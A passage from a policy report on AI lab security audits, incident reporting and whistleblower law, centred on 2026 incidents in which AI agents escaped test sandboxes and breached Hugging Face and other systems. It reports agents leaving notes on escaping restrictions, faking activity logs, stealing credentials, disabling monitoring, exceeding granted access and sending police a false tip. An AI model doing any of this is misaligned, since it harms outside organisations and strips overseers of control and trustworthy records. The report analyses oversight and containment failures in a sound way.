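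Anthropic's security certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, provide some evidence because the company had to pass audits to get them. A SOC 2 Type 2 auditor tests whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of time. The audit can expose a rule that nobody follows, but the certificate doesn't show which attackers the controls would stop. Anthropic also hires outside experts to attack its systems, and says earlier audits of its ASL-3 design led to important suggestions. Without the auditors' findings, readers can't tell how serious the weaknesses were or whether the company fixed them.

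Anthropic now promises that a third party will assess, about once a year, whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy. Anthropic specifies that this review concerns "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the company published its risk report on time without testing any of its security measures.

Anthropic must also have an outside expert examine a risk report if the report covers a model that meets the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request a review in other cases.

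The expert who reviews Anthropic's report would receive it with almost nothing removed and could publicly disagree with it. The report must describe security measures, so the review would in principle cover the security of model weights. But Anthropic requires reviewers to have experience in evaluating models' dangerous capabilities, and someone with that experience may know little about protecting a data centre. The company can split a report between reviewers with different expertise, which would help if one of them is a security specialist. Even then, the specialist would be reviewing Anthropic's description of its controls, and Anthropic has not promised reviewers the right to test them.

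### Audits required by law and audits offered voluntarily

Illinois's frontier AI law resembles California's SB 53 but also requires independent audits. If an Illinois auditor checks a company against a framework the company wrote itself, like those SB 53 requires, the audit will cover the security of model weights only as far as the company's own promises do. A company that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised SL4 and narrowly missed it.

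Such an audit could still catch a company that had described a control and never built it, which a regulator reading the framework would probably miss. To make weak security itself a reason to fail the audit, legislators would have to specify which attackers companies must withstand, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for nuclear power plants.

Congress could also use the FRONTIER Act to limit state audits before those audits have produced much evidence. If the act's federal rules required auditors to check only safety documents, companies might face less scrutiny of their security than under the state laws the act replaced.

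President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The internal controls could include protections for model weights, but a company that left these out of its audit would break no law. The accord may be most useful as a public promise that employees and journalists can hold the companies to.

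Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and describes them as having deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI (2026). People who work inside a company for months could notice a disabled control that a visiting auditor would miss. But their main job is to evaluate models, and neither pledge guarantees them access to security logs or permission to attempt a theft.

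How much these evaluators can achieve will depend on the terms they work under. An evaluator whose contract the company can end at any time has some of the same reasons to stay quiet as an employee. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this kind of access, including who pays the evaluators and how to protect their independence.

### What employees can see that auditors can't

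An engineer who uses an unrecorded route to the weights every week knows it exists without sampling 600 requests. She also knows whether the company closed it for the audit and reopened it afterwards, and she could tell an auditor in one sentence where to look.

Anthropic's policy partly relies on employees for this reason. The company shares unredacted risk reports with some staff, who can object if the public version hides something important. In July 2026 it reduced the guaranteed audience from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Everyone else with regular clearance still gets a version with few redactions. The change makes sense for security, but fewer people can now compare the full report with the public one, and the people who can are easier to identify.

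Anthropic's employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously and can choose between recipients. If the report concerns the officer responsible for the policy, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises that any non-disparagement agreement will leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the agreement exists. Those terms would have prevented much of the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The board receives quarterly updates on the reports, but the public may never hear about them.

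The wording of a company's promises also affects what employees can report outside the company. An employee who reports a breach of the framework that SB 53 makes binding is reporting a violation of the law. A missed goal on Anthropic's roadmap is much less likely to count as one, because the company describes these goals as "not hard commitments". Employees also have to work out which document contains the broken promise, and it may not be the company's best-known policy. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with security risks and critical safety incidents separately from the Preparedness Framework.

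Audits can find problems that no employee would report. A company may have a forgotten copy of its weights at a cloud provider, or an account that still works two years after its owner left. Such weaknesses can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding them, and strict limits on each employee's access make it less likely that anyone sees enough of the system to notice them. An auditor with a full inventory can check it against what is actually on the servers. Audits also don't depend on someone being brave enough to ask for them.

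The two checks would work better together if employees could contact the auditor confidentially. The auditor could then test an employee's claim without revealing that anyone had made it, for example by examining the suspect system as part of a larger routine review. The law would protect the employee only if it counted the auditor as a lawful recipient of her report. Under SB 53, an outside auditor hired by the company may not qualify.

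## The incidents of 2026: who found out, who told, and how long it took

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered other organisations' computer systems without permission, in many cases during the developers' own tests. Some employees noticed warning signs before any authority did, and the companies' defences failed even though no thief was trying to get in. The incidents therefore tested both whistleblower protection and security standards in practice.

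### The timeline

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in a supposedly isolated test reached the internet on 8 July and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. On 20 July it connected this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

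An OpenAI agent also gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, reportedly on 18 June. The Australian government reportedly received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. BBC News and The New York Times covered the case on 23 September. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed in November against five AI companies, cites both articles.

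Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Meta had made a similar admission by 26 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By early October, an AFP report published in The Standard as *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* also named Google. Mission Local reports that OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May.

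| Case | When it happened | When the company learned | When the affected party or government was told | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July, after earlier warning signs | Hugging Face found the intrusion itself; OpenAI contacted it on 20 July | The victim on 16 July, then the company on 21 July |
| OpenAI and Australian Medicare | 18 June | Not stated | 10 September | Press reports on 23 September |
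| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Not stated | The company on 30 July |
| Meta | During tests before a release | By 26 August | Not stated | The company by 26 August |
| Google | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Press reports by early October |
| OpenAI and a German website | May | Not stated | Not stated | Reuters in September |

More cases came out in October. ABC News reported on the 12th that, according to officials, an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The nonprofits' complaint also alleges that an AI model accessed Georgia's vote-count data from behind a paywall.

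OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity eight days after the intrusion began and contacted Hugging Face about a day later. The Medicare dates don't show whether OpenAI was unaware of the access for most of the 84 days or knew about it and kept quiet. Whistleblower protection could have shortened the delay only if an employee knew about the access; otherwise, only better monitoring would have helped.

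OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General's lawsuit against the company, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. The technical report partly supports both accounts. OpenAI noticed the activity itself, but three days after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and it confirmed the connection only after contacting Hugging Face.

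### What some employees already knew

In late May an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It shut the service down and made some changes, then resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the intrusion at Hugging Face began.

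According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. An internal report that reached those leaders might therefore have helped more than a call to a regulator. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The signs were probably less obvious at the time than they are in a report written afterwards, but in May the team had seen agents break the same rule that agents broke in July.

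The public first heard about earlier warning signs from unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), which appeared in late July, about a month before OpenAI's technical report. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 attorneys general from other states quoted Reuters' reporting in a letter to OpenAI on 3 August. According to that reporting, an agent in one earlier case had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal restrictions. People familiar with the company's training practices also said tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

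OpenAI later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study the agents' behaviour, but limited what they could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they covered 7–13 July, while Mission Local says the period began on 26 June. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded, although employees could have answered some of those questions.

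### Whether the companies had to report

None of these cases clearly triggered a legal duty to report. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face incident, so the only relevant trigger in California's SB 53 was a model deceiving its developer, and the law excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered the deception arguable because public reports in July didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to see whether models would attack a real company. The act also requires an increased catastrophic risk, which is the hardest condition to meet because the attack did limited financial damage.

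California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. METR published its findings 16 days later. Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover the Anthropic, Meta or German cases either. The same reasoning probably applies to the Medicare case. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident the same way, so New York's shorter deadline would not have helped. Arnold and Llerena note that even when a report is mandatory, the company has to provide little more than the date and a brief summary.

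According to a Reuters explainer published by CNA, no general US rule requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that hasn't caused concrete harm. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they decide it is material to investors. This rule covers Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company), but an intrusion into somebody else's system may not be material to their investors. State data breach laws apply when certain personal information gets out. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently linked to cybersecurity tests.

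The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market. OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model it never released, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so OpenAI may have had a duty to report if that model was already on the EU market.

OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities anyway, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But when reporting is voluntary, the company chooses which incidents the public hears about. By mid-November OpenAI had published 27 cases in which it lost control of its agents, although California says the company admitted to more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that that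 figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Outsiders can't check whether the unpublished cases are trivial.

Federal law could also override state reporting rules before states strengthen them. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately, writing that it would have barred states from requiring AI companies to report incidents. Anthropic says it will rewrite the part that overrides state law.

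### If an employee had warned the state

Suppose an OpenAI security engineer in San Francisco investigated the alarm on 27 June and disagreed with the decision to continue the test. Suppose also that she told California's Attorney General the next day that agents were escaping their restrictions and might attack another company, and that OpenAI dismissed her for it.

SB 53 might have protected her. Her job would probably make her a covered employee, and she was warning about a model that could carry out a cyberattack without human oversight. But she would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could point out that the real attack fell far below that threshold. She could answer that what matters under the law is what she had reason to believe in June, when nobody knew what the agents would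 attack.

She would have been safer reporting a violation of the law, because California's general whistleblower statute protects such reports. For example, she could have reported that OpenAI was breaking a containment promise in its published safety framework, if it had made one, or that it was misleading the public about its tests. The Attorney General made a similar allegation in November, claiming that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight. The lawsuit makes it look more reasonable to believe that the company was misleading the public, though no court has ruled on the allegation.

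Federal law gave her no clear protection. S. 1792, the pending whistleblower bill, would probably have covered her, because she believed the company had failed to respond to a specific danger. A colleague in Dublin could not have relied on the EU's whistleblower rules for the AI Act either, because they did not apply until 2 August.

A warning could have helped Hugging Face. Agents had already used Hugging Face accounts without permission in May, so an employee who knew this might have thought of warning Hugging Face. But neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects a report to a potential victim.

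The Attorney General would have had two weeks to act before the intrusion. He had no clear power under SB 53 to stop the test, but he could have asked OpenAI about it. The 15 attorneys general did something similar in August, when they asked OpenAI to stop this kind of testing until the company could show that the testing was safe. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish staff for protected whistleblowing or for reporting "unlawful or harmful activities". They couldn't create legal protection by letter, but they warned OpenAI that 15 states would notice if it retaliated.

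### What security against thieves would have done

RAND's security levels are about thieves, but nobody had to steal OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them itself.

Even a strict limit on outgoing data would have done little to hinder the agents. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. At an assumed ten kilobytes of outgoing data per action, the total would be 176 megabytes. A connection limited to one megabit per second could send that in about 23 minutes, but would take about 185 days to send two terabytes of model weights.

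Other measures help against both problems:

| Measure | Against a thief | Against a model acting outward |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks on staff | Helps against insiders | Almost no effect |
| Two-person approval for copying weights | Makes secret copying harder | Little effect while the model runs normally |
| Low limit on outgoing data | Can delay the theft of large files for months | Little effect, because commands are small |
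| Network with no internet connection | Blocks remote theft | Blocks remote attacks |
| Separate, short-lived passwords for each task | Limit what a stolen password can open | Limit what an agent can reach |
| Monitoring that the model can't alter | Reveals unusual copying | Reveals unauthorised actions |
| Automatic shutdown after a serious alarm | Can interrupt a theft | Can interrupt an attack |

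The incidents at OpenAI show why monitoring has to be out of the model's reach. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a cybersecurity monitoring tool. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

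The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. An agent with enough access could conceivably copy model weights or give someone else a way to take them. Containing models is therefore part of protecting their weights, even under a security standard that covers only theft.

An alarm does little good unless a person or an automatic control stops the model. Staff saw the alarm on 27 June and let the test continue. California alleges that when another agent escaped on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before people intervened. OpenAI had already tightened its controls by that date. A useful standard would specify which alarms stop a run automatically and who may restart it.

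### Employees who spoke openly

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for slower AI development. The "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 had 13 signatories.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of racing ahead irresponsibly. He said the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, politicians in both parties, including some who rarely take part in debates about AI, responded by calling for new rules.

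Some employees felt free to say that their industry was dangerous. On 11 September, Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

But an opinion about the future of AI doesn't reveal confidential information, and a company can't easily punish 1,000 people for signing a letter. An employee who knows about a particular failed test is much more exposed. The specific information about OpenAI's missed warnings came from unnamed sources, as did The Wall Street Journal's report in late September that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that frequently ignored instructions.

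Open criticism is weak evidence that employees don't need legal protection. It can't show how many others stayed silent, or whether a better law would have persuaded them to speak. Those who spoke may also have had savings, other job offers or an unusual tolerance for risk.

### Dismissals and the search for leaks

Devin Kim, an early engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for repeatedly warning about safety. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports his claim that a manager dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his findings to colleagues. xAI had not commented. California's SB 53 took effect more than three months after Kim's dismissal, so his case will probably test the state's older whistleblower laws.

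OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. All three had recently written publicly about AI safety. According to The Wall Street Journal, as relayed in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, the company had started looking for a leak after a September article about the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three of passing confidential details to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on the encrypted app Signal.

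The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the three researchers' open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, described in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely.

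OpenAI responded that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, which gives no details of the alleged breach. Wiblin, who wants more employees to object publicly, considers the reasons first given to the researchers weak and probably a pretext. The leak inquiry could instead explain why the company dismissed all three at once. No one can check either account without the evidence OpenAI collected.

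Even a justified leak inquiry can deter whistleblowers. An employee who had written to the Attorney General from her personal phone would have good reason to worry if her employer asked to see the phone. If she refused, the company might suspect her of leaking.

The dismissals could also make outside evaluations less useful. OpenAI says it is still committed to embedding outside assessors and is finalising contracts with them. The assessors will depend on what employees tell them, but neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 clearly protects those conversations. Unless the contracts state what employees may share, they will have to guess which disclosures could get them dismissed.
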